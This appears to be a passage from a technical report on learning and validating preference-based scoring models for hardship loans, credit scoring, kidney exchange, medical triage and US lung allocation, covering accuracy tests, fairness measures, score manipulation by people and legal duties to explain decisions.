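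Comparing two models takes more questions, because only the questions on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose two models make the same prediction for 90 of 100 questions, and the first is right on seven of the other ten. If the models were equally accurate, the first would still get at least seven of those ten right 17% of the time.

The fund should hold out whole applicants, so that it tests the model on people who are not in the training data. An analyst who chooses among several models by their held-out scores needs another set of unused answers to test the chosen model, because its high score may be due to luck.

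### The person's own consistency and simple rules

A person's consistency limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, that limit was 86 to 88% on the hard pairs. It would be about 93% if half the test pairs were hard and half easy. On data from the same experiments, Cousins and colleagues tried a drift–diffusion model, which uses response times as well as choices. Its accuracy was 88 to 89%, no better than that of logistic regression.

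Simple rules provide the lower benchmark. Choosing by repayment alone matches the fund's weighted sum on seven of the ten possible pairs, and using equal weights matches it on five. A model that gets eight right is therefore only one pair better than the repayment rule.

A model fitted to another person is often a harder baseline to beat. In the larger kidney study, models of different participants agreed on about three quarters of all possible pairs of patients, although for some participants agreement was only about half. If a colleague's weights predict the manager's answers as well as her own do, her model has probably learned what most people think and little that is specific to her.

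### Comparing methods on shared data

Researchers also compare methods on shared datasets in which each case has a recorded class and each criterion has an agreed direction. Zhou and colleagues used four such datasets of human judgments: ERA (accepting or rejecting employees), ESL (selecting employees), LEV (evaluating lecturers) and SWD (social workers' decisions). The table shows the percentage of test cases that each method put in the right class after learning from 200 examples.

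| Method | ERA (9 classes) | ESL (9) | LEV (5) | SWD (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 18.1 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| UTADIS | 24.8 | 68.5 | 59.4 | 55.7 |
| Proportional odds, additive curves | 25.1 | 69.8 | 60.2 | 56.7 |
| Proportional odds, straight lines | 25.4 | 69.6 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| Support vector machine | 22.9 | 66.5 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
| Random forest | 22.1 | 63.6 | 55.0 | 51.7 |

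The two standard machine-learning methods did worse than UTADIS on every dataset, and also with 50 or 100 examples. They had to learn from the data whether higher values of each criterion were better or worse, and the researchers did not tune the random forest. In a simulation where one criterion was best at a middle value, the support vector machine reached 81% with 160 examples, while an additive model that assumed more was always better reached 70%. With 20 examples, the additive models did better.

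Small differences in accuracy between methods can depend on how their settings are chosen. With 20 examples from the university ranking, proportional odds was 0.9 points more accurate than squared-error UTADIS when cross-validation chose the settings, and 0.9 points less accurate when the settings were fixed in advance. Both differences have a standard error of 0.5 points, so neither is strong evidence that one method is more accurate.

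The evidence on MR-Sort, the Choquet integral and neural networks comes from older studies, because Zhou and colleagues did not test them. In 2019, Sobrie, Mousseau and Pirlot found that MR-Sort was about as accurate as UTADIS and as choquistic regression, which puts a Choquet integral inside a logistic model. In 2023, Martyn and Kadziński trained neural versions of several MCDA models on nine two-class problems with 120 to 1,728 cases. Zhou and colleagues report that the neural versions beat the corresponding UTADIS models on every dataset except ERA.

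*Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) lets each criterion interact with at most one other. It reported higher accuracy than UTADIS, but it also changed the loss function, the penalty on complexity and the rule for assigning classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the interactions caused the gain. The assignment rule alone can have a large effect. In one of the paper's examples, chosen to show the contrast, four rules applied to the same scores put one new case in three different classes.

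### What the labels measure

High accuracy on any of these benchmarks shows that a method can recover a formula or predict a fact, but it is little evidence that the method can learn what people think is fair. The university classes come from a published formula. Zhou and colleagues also used 209 computers sorted by performance, 392 cars sorted by fuel economy, and 1,728 cars sorted by a fixed rule. *Data-driven Preference Learning Methods for Sorting Problems with Multiple Temporal Criteria* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to separate high-value from low-value players of a mobile game by their purchases and behaviour.

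The four datasets of human judgments are closer to the fund's problem, but someone who rates a job applicant may be predicting performance as well as expressing a priority. If the labels reflect the raters' biases, a model that copies those biases will score better on held-out labels than one that avoids them.

Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. On ERA, no method got more than about 26% right. The raters may have disagreed with one another, the table may lack something they considered, or the models may have the wrong form. Repeated judgments of the same cases would help distinguish these explanations.

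### Checking the direction of every criterion

Since the fund has agreed that higher values count in an applicant's favour, its model should never lower a score when one criterion improves and the others stay the same. If repayment is measured in steps of five points, hardship in whole points and waiting time in whole weeks, there are 2,079 possible applicants and 5,718 ways to raise one criterion by one step. A computer can check all of these increases in moments, even if the model is a neural network too complex for people to interpret.

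A model can have high held-out accuracy even when it wrongly gives a criterion a negative weight. Zhou and colleagues tried fitting scores to the middle of each class by least squares, without forbidding negative weights. Given the true class limits and 320 universities, the method gave one of the five criteria a negative weight in all 100 samples. It still put about 89% of the other universities in the right class.

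Fageot and colleagues' definition of monotonicity suggests a second check, this time of the learning procedure. The analyst changes one answer from "D over A" to "A over D", refits the model and checks that A's score has not fallen. If it has, a caseworker could lower an applicant's score by choosing her in a comparison.

### Whether the top places hold

The usual measures of ranking error treat every position alike. One of them, the Kendall distance, counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If the fund's order is B, D, A, E, C, a model that swaps B and D is at a distance of 1, and so is a model that swaps E and C. Only the first swap changes who gets the loan. Hüllermeier and Słowiński mention measures that give the top places more weight. A fund with one loan can also count how often the model picks the right person.

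The fund also needs to know whether small changes in the weights would change who comes first, because nobody can justify the weights exactly. Suppose its staff would accept any weight on repayment from 0.45 to 0.55 and any weight on hardship from 0.25 to 0.35, with the remaining weight on waiting. If all these combinations count equally, B comes first under 68% of them, D under 21%, A under 9% and E under 2%. C comes last under all of them. The fund can safely turn C down if it has four loans to give, but if it has only one, it should look more closely at the top applicants.

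*Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (2022) describes a similar check for the classes that UTADIS assigns.

### Subgroups

An average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 90% of the test questions concern applicants from the north of the city and 10% applicants from the south. A model that is right 90% of the time for the north and 50% of the time for the south has an overall accuracy of 86%. Hüllermeier and Słowiński warn that optimising average performance may reduce a model's accuracy for an ethnic minority to benefit a larger group.

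With 100 test questions, only ten would concern the south, so the results for that region would have the same problem as a short test. The fund should therefore ask extra questions about small groups. It should also compare each group's share of loans under the new rule with its share under current practice, since a model can be equally accurate for every group and still move loans from one group to another.

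### The kidney exchange study

When one decision changes the options for the next, an organisation has to simulate the whole system to see who gains and who loses. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, is an early study that covers the whole process, from a first survey to simulated transplants.

The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to leave out. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependents. The researchers kept the first three attributes. Their instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

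The researchers gave each attribute two values, which made eight types of patient. Another 289 people then compared all 28 possible pairs, and half of them saw each pair in the opposite order. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type one score. If one type's score is twice another's, the model predicts that people will choose it twice as often as the other.

The last column of the table shows evenly spaced scores that they used in a later test.

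| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Chosen | Score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
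| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 6% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Heavy drinking divides a patient's score by 6 to 10, depending on their age and whether they have had cancer. The researchers fitted the scores to all 8,092 answers, so they had none left for a held-out test.

Respondents had only compared one patient with another, never two patients with three. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients that the available swaps can serve. It then chooses the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that serve that many patients.

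They compared this algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations of five years each. Patients and their donors joined and left the pool every day, and half of the planned transplants fell through. Both algorithms matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm matched every type at about that rate, while the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Under the new algorithm, match rates rose for three of the four types of 30-year-old and fell for three of the four types of 70-year-old.

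Nearly all of this change affected patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB. Among them, those with high scores became more likely to be matched, and those with low scores became less likely.

The researchers then replaced the fitted scores with the evenly spaced ones, which keep the same order, and the results were almost identical. The two sets of scores can still disagree. Serving one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type has a higher total than serving two of the second type under the fitted scores (1.003 to 0.473), but a lower total under the evenly spaced ones (1.993 to 1.998). Such conflicts evidently made little difference in this pool. A loan fund can't assume the same, because small changes to its weights can change the winner even when the weights stay in the same order.

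Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using the scores in a real exchange. Nobody showed the respondents how much worse older patients with blood type O would fare in the simulation, so we don't know whether they would have accepted its results. A fund can check this with little effort by simulating a year of loans and showing the results to the staff whose answers it used.

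A simulation should also include the rest of the system's rules. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spain's programme chooses swaps. The programme first maximises the number of transplants, then the number of separate exchanges, then the number of back-up links in case someone drops out, and finally the total weight. Learned scores used as those weights would affect the choice only when several solutions tied on the first three objectives.

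### Cases unlike those that people compared

A model can pass all these tests and still fail later when it is used on new kinds of cases. The fund's staff compared applicants who had waited up to 20 weeks. Suppose a new applicant has a 60% chance of repayment and two points of hardship, but has waited 52 weeks. If the formula extends the straight line beyond 20 weeks, waiting alone adds 0.52 to her score. Her total of 0.58 puts her ahead of B, although nobody said that a year's wait should outweigh everything else.

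The fund can cap each criterion at the end of its range or send cases outside it to a person. Unusual combinations of values need the same care, even when each value is within its range. There can also be gaps within a range. The kidney survey's questions covered only patients aged 30 and 70, so a score for a 50-year-old would depend on the analyst's assumption about how the score changes between those ages.

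### Learning a stand-in for the reason

Suppose the manager favours applicants who are close to eviction, which the table doesn't record, and these applicants have usually waited longest. A model trained on her answers will learn to favour applicants with long waits. It will also predict her held-out answers well, because the same correlation holds in the test data. If the fund then clears its backlog, waiting time will no longer indicate who is close to eviction, and the model will no longer rank the people she wanted to help above other applicants.

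The analyst can test for this by adding the suspected reason to the questions and checking whether the original criterion still matters. One participant in Cousins and colleagues' data gave great weight to patients' drinking, even though the comparisons separately showed how many years of life each patient would gain. That person probably cared about drinking for reasons beyond its link to a shorter life after the transplant.

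In a well-known example from American health care, a score used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need when selecting patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the health care system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the score underestimated Black patients' need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The score was based on cost records, not people's choices, but a reward model whose criteria include past spending could fail in the same way.

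### Changing the data to change the score

Once people know what a score rewards, they have a reason to change the data. In the loan fund, one extra point of hardship would put either D or A ahead of B. A caseworker assigns these points, so a sympathetic one could decide who gets the loan without breaking any written rule. Applicants might also join the queue before they need money, because each week of waiting adds 0.01 to their score.

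Camacho and Conover (2011) found clear signs of such behaviour in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, a study of a Colombian poverty score calculated from household interviews. After local officials learned the formula, the number of households scoring just on the eligible side of the cut-off jumped sharply. That formula did not come from pairwise choices either, but officials could exploit it because they knew it and helped to collect the data. Both could also be true of a loan fund.

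Before launch, the fund can calculate how many places an applicant would gain from one more unit of each criterion. It can also find out who supplies the value for each criterion and whether anyone checks it. It should require the best evidence for criteria that are both influential and easy to change. It can also record how many applicants now fall just above and just below each cut-off, so that it can spot a later jump.

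## Applying the methods to credit and triage

Lenders and hospitals keep records, such as who repaid and who survived, that can be used to train forecasting models. Those records don't show how much extra risk a lender should accept to lend to more people, or how to weigh a long wait against a more urgent need. Credit researchers have concentrated on forecasting, while most triage studies are about priorities.

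### What repayment records can and cannot settle

*A Multicriteria Hierarchical Discrimination Approach for Credit Risk Problems* (Kosmidou, Doumpos and Zopounidis, 2002) describes a three-step procedure for commercial lenders. The lender estimates its gain if an applicant repays and its loss if she defaults, uses the probability of default to calculate the expected net gain, and lends if the result is positive. For example, a lender that gains £100 on a repaid loan and loses £600 on a default would lend to anyone whose probability of default is below 100 / (100 + 600), or 14.3%.

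Past loans can supply the probability and both amounts, but they can't show whether this is the right policy. For example, if the lender raises its charges so that each repaid loan earns £150, and default rates stay the same, the limit rises to 20%. More people can then borrow, but borrowers who already qualified pay more, and repayment records can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

A lender may also want similar lending rates across neighbourhoods. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that stakeholders should first state their preferences over outcomes, such as repayment and equal access, and an algorithm should then search for the policy that best satisfies them. The heart transplant study followed the same order.

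### Credit models fitted to past defaults

Most MCDA research on credit is about predicting default. Doumpos and Zopounidis (2014), in *Credit Scoring*, describe scoring for business and consumer loans as a statistical classification problem, because the models learn from records of default. They give three reasons to use MCDA methods anyway. Lenders usually want a score that never gets worse when an applicant's data improve, analysts and regulators need to understand the score, and the risk classes have an order that many standard methods ignore. Banks are also familiar with the additive form. In a survey that Doumpos and Zopounidis cite, every major German bank questioned used an additive scoring model.

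They illustrate UTADIS, the sorting version of UTA, with 10,716 yearly records of Greek trading firms from 2007 to 2010, of which 248 were defaults. A model that always predicted "no default" would be right 97.7% of the time but would miss every default. Their linear programme therefore divides the total error in each class by the number of cases in that class. With the whole sample as training data, an error on a defaulting firm would count 42 times as much as an equal error on a sound one.

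This technical fix contains a value judgment. A lender that applied the same ratio to its decisions would refuse anyone with more than a 2.3% chance of default, rather than the 14.3% in the example above. It is reasonable to use the class sizes to fit a model when defaults are rare, but the lender should set its threshold from its own costs and aims.

Other studies compare MCDA methods with statistical ones. *Business failure prediction using the UTADIS multicriteria analysis method* (1999) tests UTADIS and three variants against discriminant, logit and probit analysis on firms that had failed or survived. *Credit risk assessment using a multicriteria hierarchical discrimination approach* makes a similar comparison on 1,411 firms from a Greek bank's loan portfolio. *A Multicriteria Outranking Modeling Approach for Credit Rating* (2011) fits ELECTRE TRI, an outranking method, to a large sample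 of Greek firms with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate models and keeps the better ones. The paper reports good classification results.

Doumpos and Zopounidis conclude that MCDA models are often more accurate than popular alternatives. They developed some of these models, so comparisons by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

AHP has a different role because it needs no examples. *Adaptive credit scoring*, by Koh, Choy and Cheong, proposes combining AHP with historical data on the likelihood of default. Analysts have also applied AHP to a major bank's mortgage scoring system. Expert judgment is most useful where records are scarce. Doumpos and Zopounidis give the example of project finance, in which a lender funds a single large venture and may have few comparable cases.

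### Credit models fitted to experts' judgments

Other models learn from the decisions of credit officers or rating agencies. *Qualitative modelling of credit scoring* (2002) describes most credit scores as attempts to automate analysts' informal judgments. The accuracy of these models measures how well they agree with the experts, not with later repayments.

Kosmidou and colleagues tested M.H.DIS, a relative of UTADIS, on two such problems. M.H.DIS sorts cases in stages. At each stage it fits two additive functions, one for the best remaining class and one for all the classes below it, and assigns a case to the best remaining class if the first function gives it the higher score. One linear programme minimises the total size of the errors, an integer programme then reduces their number, and a second linear programme widens the gap between the two functions.

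The first problem used 39 firms from a Greek development bank, sorted into those it could finance without hesitation, those that needed further investigation and those it should refuse. The second used 67 credit card applications that officers at the National Bank of Greece had approved or rejected in May and June 2000. The researchers repeatedly held out a few cases, fitted each method to the rest and tested it on the held-out cases.

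| Method | Firms, 3 classes (% correct) | Card applications, 2 classes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| M.H.DIS | 75.1 | 62.2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 72.7 | 58.0 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | – | 59.2 |
| Logit analysis | 70.9 | 57.2 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 |

M.H.DIS was the most accurate on both problems, but its lead was small. The researchers ran 150 repetitions for the firms and 250 for the applications, all reusing the same few cases, so the averages are less certain than those numbers suggest. On the card applications, M.H.DIS matched 95% of the decisions it was fitted to but only 62% of the others. The officers may have been inconsistent or used information that wasn't on the form, and a flexible model can easily overfit 67 cases.

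Age had the largest average weight in the card model, at 29% in the function for approved applications and 22% in the one for rejected applications. To find out whether age should have that much weight, the bank would need to compare the officers' decisions with later repayments, but it has repayment records only for the applicants they approved.

The criteria for assessing firms also included judgments, such as quality of management. This criterion had the highest average weight, 34%, in the function that described low-risk firms. In the function for the other firms, it came second at 28%, behind a profitability ratio at 45%. A lender that relies on such judgments should check whether two analysts give the same firm the same rating.

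*A multicriteria outranking approach for modeling corporate credit ratings* (Doumpos and Figueira, 2019) builds rating models from expert judgment instead of fitting them to past decisions. The models use ELECTRE TRI-nC, a method that describes each class by typical examples. Doumpos and Figueira compared the results with the categories that three agencies had given to European firms. A disagreement doesn't show which rating was wrong, because the agencies' categories are also opinions about risk.

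*An MCDA based approach for creditworthiness assessment* (Corazza, Funari and Siviero, 2008) found fewer such studies than the subject's importance would suggest. None of the credit studies described here reports that a lender put the fitted model into use.

### Asking people which errors and inequalities are acceptable

Studies that fit lending rules or fairness criteria to people's pairwise choices are even rarer. The closest method is metric elicitation, which *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* introduced in 2018. People compare two prediction systems by the errors each would make, and an algorithm infers how they weigh one type of error against the other.

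Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, carried out the first user study. Ten people, mostly without expertise in machine learning or healthcare, chose between systems for diagnosing cancer. Each screen showed how many patients out of 100 each system would classify correctly and incorrectly. The researchers assumed that people value a system by

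a × (healthy people cleared) + (1 − a) × (cancers caught).

With this formula, the best system flags every patient whose probability of cancer is at least a. Finding someone's weight is therefore the same as finding a threshold, and each round of four comparisons halves the range it could be in.

The fitted values of a ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. At the lowest value, missing a cancer is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and at the highest it is 1.8 times as bad. Each person then made 15 more random comparisons, and the fitted rule matched between 73% and 100% of their choices, averaging 91%. Nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, which supports asking for choices instead. However, Ali and colleagues did not compare their rule with a simpler one. Everyone thought missed cancers were worse, so a rule that always chose the system that caught more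 cancers might have predicted many of the same answers.

The calculation also applies to loans. The fund's outranking rule required a repayment probability of at least 80%, so it refused anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. If errors were the only concern, this threshold would imply that a default is four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. The trustees may not have realised they were choosing this ratio.

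*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the theory to differences between groups. Its preliminary study, also with ten people, covered only types of error, so it doesn't show whether people can make consistent choices about group fairness. The sample was also small for the field. According to *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), online experiments at a leading conference on human–computer interaction averaged 224 participants.

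Researchers have asked people about fairness in lending more directly. *Effort-aware Fairness* describes a 2019 study that tested which of three definitions of fairness crowdworkers preferred for loan decisions. In *I think this is fair*, 26 people without AI expertise examined a credit-rating model trained on data about 1,000 German applicants. They chose which features to protect, how to measure fairness for each one and how large a difference to accept.

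Researchers have proposed 109 fairness measures, and the choice matters because even two common ones can give different results. Demographic parity compares approval rates between groups, while equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. If a smaller share of southern applicants than northern ones would repay, the loan fund could satisfy equal opportunity but fail demographic parity.

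The participants often chose different measures for different features, and some preferred to design their own. They also set stricter limits than experts usually do. Experts commonly allow one group's approval rate to fall to 80% of another's, or a gap of ten percentage points. But the participants didn't choose between complete policies, so their answers don't show how many defaults they would accept to meet a stricter limit.

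### Learning which applicants are similar

Another approach starts from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone has to decide which people are similar. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn this from questions such as "Is B more similar to D or to E?" If d is the distance between two people, their model sets

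P(B is closer to E) = σ(d²(B, D) − d²(B, E)).

Suppose the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences on the rescaled criteria, weighted by 5, 3 and 2. It is then 0.753 between B and D and 0.288 between B and E, so the model predicts that a caseworker will answer "E" 61% of the time. The weights measure how much a difference on each criterion makes two people unlike each other, not which of the two should get a loan.

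Olson and colleagues prove that, if the answers follow the model, their algorithm approaches the true distances as the number of people and the running time grow. The algorithm recovered known distances in their experiments, but they used credit only as a motivating example.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, also asks how far apart the scores of two similar people may be. Suppose the fund's staff say that E is similar to B and B is similar to D, and that forecasts for similar applicants may differ by at most three percentage points. The forecasts for E and D may then differ by at most six points, although nobody compared the two directly. Their forecasts are 75% and 90%, a difference of 15 points, which is nine more than allowed.

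Shah shows that the scores can be adjusted without changing any of them by more than half the largest excess, and that no smaller limit is possible. Here that limit is 4.5 points, which gives 79.5% for E, 82.5% for B and 85.5% for D. Two judgments of similarity would therefore move E from fourth to second in the fund's weighted sum and D from second to fourth, and the new forecasts might be less accurate. The fund could limit differences in the final scores instead.

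A model moved to a new community can need larger changes to its scores if it must also meet the old community's standard. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The old standard limits the gap between neighbouring scores to 1/3, and the new one limits the first and last gaps to 1/6. Meeting only the new standard requires changing scores by up to 1/12, but meeting both requires changes of up to 1/6. With more people, the difference can be much greater.

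Individual fairness can also miss unequal treatment between districts. If staff compare people only within each district, a model that scores everyone in the north 1 and everyone in the south 0 passes every test. Shah points out that preventing this requires comparisons between communities. Shah's elicitation studies use data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, so they don't test the approach on loans.

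### Duties to explain and oversee credit decisions

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. Refused applicants are entitled to the specific main reasons, and telling them only that they didn't reach the required score isn't enough. The Act also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age, though limited exceptions allow some scoring systems to use age. Federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review an automated refusal.

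European law goes further on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where it permits them, people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula alone doesn't provide one.

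The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review. The EU's AI Act also classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires effective human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check which date applies.

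A weighted sum makes it easy to find the main reasons for a decision. Compared with B, applicant C loses 0.125 on repayment and 0.04 on waiting, and gains 0.06 on hardship, so the fund can say that C's repayment forecast was the main reason for the refusal. But the forecast is itself a score, and the weighted sum is little help unless the fund can also examine the forecasting model and explain what lowered C's forecast, such as high debts.

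### Priorities between patients

In 2023, Caroline Johnston and colleagues asked 193 people recruited through Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of policies for sharing scarce hospital resources among COVID-19 patients. They were testing a robust elicitation method that Phebe Vayanos and others had developed. As Boresta and colleagues describe it, the method keeps every set of weights consistent with the answers and chooses questions that improve the worst case. It did 21% better than random questions at recommending policies that people valued. The respondents weren't responsible for patients.

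In New Zealand, clinicians have used pairwise choices to build points systems for surgical waiting lists, such as those for hip and knee replacements and coronary bypass surgery. In their method, PAPRIKA, they choose between two imaginary patients who differ on only two criteria. For example, one might have severe pain and a moderate loss of mobility, and the other moderate pain and a severe loss of mobility. Software works out which other choices follow from each answer, skips those questions and calculates points that fit the answers. Hospital staff can then add up a patient's points by hand. Questions about two criteria are easier to answer than comparisons of whole cases, but they don't reveal whether the importance of pain depends on a third criterion.

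Zhou and colleagues cite a 2016 MCDA study that sorted heart patients into classes requiring different intensities of observation. Sorting patients this way is closer to emergency triage than ranking them is, because staff need to know what to do for each patient as well as who comes first.

In 2022 DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched In the Moment, a programme to study decisions on which trusted experts disagree, such as battlefield triage. Its researchers try to measure the attributes that shape a person's decisions, build algorithms that match those attributes, and test whether people will trust the algorithms to decide. The programme funds research rather than a triage system in service. Its aim also differs from a hospital committee's, because an algorithm that matches one medic's priorities may win that medic's trust, but patients may reasonably want the same priorities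 whoever is on duty.

### Language models in emergency department planning

For their October 2026 study of language models, Boresta and colleagues took 11 emergency department plans from an earlier simulation. Average waits ranged from 85 to 100 minutes, and a minor injuries unit opened for 21 to 84 hours a week. No plan was better than another on both measures.

The researchers fitted a weight on waiting time to 24 pairs of plans and tested it on the other 31. The answers depended heavily on which plan came first, as the section on biases describes. The larger model in its operations role gave some of the clearest evidence of a trade-off, with a fitted weight of 0.64. At that weight, cutting the average wait by one minute is worth 7.6 opening hours a week. The 95% interval for the weight is 0.58 to 0.80, which corresponds to 5.8 to 16.8 opening hours a week per minute.

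That uncertainty affects which plan is chosen. One plan has a wait of 88.9 minutes and 56 opening hours, and another has 89.9 minutes and 48 hours. The first is better if cutting the wait by a minute is worth more than about 8.1 extra opening hours. The second plan is better under the fitted weight, but the first is better under the average of 1,000 re-estimated weights.

Boresta and colleagues therefore also used robust optimisation, which chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across the interval. In five of the six combinations of model and role, this plan differed from the one chosen using the average weight. But robust optimisation doesn't help when the answers are uninformative. For the smaller model's patient and physician roles, the interval ran from 0 to 1, so the answers had no effect and the method chose the same plan for both.

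The study measures waiting time by averaging the mean waits of eight groups, defined by urgency and treatment unit, with equal weight for each group. Equal weighting is a value judgment, because it counts a one-minute reduction for the most urgent patients in one unit as much as the same reduction for a less urgent group, whatever the sizes of the groups. Clinicians would need to decide whether equal weights are appropriate before comparing plans. The study doesn't show that any of the plans would improve care.

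### Choosing a method for each setting

The table suggests a starting point for four organisations.

| Setting | Cases and judges | Vetoes | Explanation | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship loan fund | Few past loans; a few caseworkers and trustees | Minimum chance of repayment | Reasons for each refusal | Boundaries for eligibility, then a weighted sum |
| Large consumer lender | Thousands of past loans; a board of directors | Legal and affordability limits | Specific reasons, and human review in the EU | Statistical forecast, then choices between outcomes |
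| Emergency triage | Many patients; a panel of clinicians | Danger signs | Clear at the bedside | Ordered classes with fixed boundaries |
| Surgical waiting list | Hundreds or thousands of patients; a panel of clinicians | Few, if urgent cases go elsewhere | Clear to patients and their doctors | Points from pairwise choices |

The loan fund has too few defaults to build a complex forecast and too few judges to fit a flexible reward model. It can decide eligibility with the MR-Sort rule from the section on outranking, which admits B and D. The weighted sum then ranks B ahead of D, 0.560 to 0.545. The fund can tell A that another week of waiting, or three more points of hardship, would have made A eligible. It can tell C and E that they fell below the 80% repayment boundary and explain what lowered their forecasts. The trustees must be willing to defend that boundary, since it excludes the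 applicant in the greatest hardship.

A large lender has enough data to estimate default risk with logistic regression or an additive model whose curves can move in only one direction. These models produce probabilities, which the lender needs to set prices and limits. UTADIS can produce similar curves, but its scores aren't probabilities. The lender can then set the approval threshold by asking its board to choose between policies based on their outcomes. Suppose that, for every 1,000 applicants, a strict policy makes 600 loans with 18 defaults and a looser one makes 700 loans with 30 defaults. A board that prefers the looser policy accepts 12 more defaults in return for 88 more repaid loans, so it treats a default as less than about 7.3 times as important as a repaid loan. Comparing more pairs of policies can narrow the range for this ratio, and the comparisons can also include differences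 in outcomes between neighbourhoods.

In emergency triage, compensation can be dangerous. If a department simply adds up points, a patient with a sprained ankle who is in enough pain and has waited long enough could rank ahead of one with a dangerously low oxygen level. Clinicians should first agree which signs put someone in the most urgent class regardless of everything else. They can then set boundaries for the remaining criteria and sort some example patients. Based on the experiments that Figueira and colleagues report, about 12 examples might be enough to infer the weights for six criteria once the boundaries are agreed. The department can later check whether patients in the lower classes deteriorated unexpectedly. This check tests its assessment of urgency, but not its choice of whom to treat first when two patients are equally urgent.

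A surgical waiting list needs a complete order, and patients join and leave it every day. A fixed points system suits this better than PROMETHEE or ELECTRE III because, with fixed points, one patient's departure can't reverse the order of two others. The panel can use pairwise choices to set the points, then compare the resulting order with its own ranking of some real patients. If the panel repeatedly disagrees with the points for certain patients, such as those with both severe pain and a dependent child, it may need to add points for that combination.

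## How elicited weights have worked in US lung allocation

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked candidates for donor lungs by a weighted sum called the lung Composite Allocation Score. An AHP survey helped set the weights, so the score's history gives some evidence of how elicited weights work in a national system. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the country's allocation rules through a Board and specialist committees. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the OPTN.

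### The weights implied by the old rules

Under the previous rules, a donor's lungs went first to compatible candidates within 250 nautical miles, in order of a score that gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant. If nobody in that circle was suitable, the offer moved to a wider one. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that a candidate 248 miles away therefore came before a higher-scoring candidate 252 miles away. The OPTN wanted to remove these boundaries and make distance one criterion among several, an approach it calls continuous distribution.

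It first asked how much weight its existing rules gave to each criterion. The research firm RTI International used revealed-preference analysis, which infers weights from past decisions instead of survey answers. The analysts looked for a points formula that would roughly reproduce the match runs, which are the ordered lists of candidates that the rules produce for each donor. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that proximity to the donor had a weight of 81%.

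The 81% weight on proximity depends heavily on the range of distances used. The analysis compared a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far to transport lungs. Alcorn notes that over more realistic distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%. As a rough illustration, if points had fallen linearly with distance, a range of 500 miles would have given proximity 33% and urgency 25%. The weights also summarise a written policy, so they don't show what anyone at the OPTN would have preferred.

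### Eight minutes of comparisons

Between August and October 2020, the OPTN asked people with an interest in transplants to compare six criteria in pairs on AHP's scale. Of the 196 who took part, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. They spent eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds on each of 16 comparisons. The OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee did its own AHP exercise. The table shows both sets of weights and, in the last column, the score the OPTN eventually adopted.

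| Criterion | Implied by old rules | Community survey | Committee | Score from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
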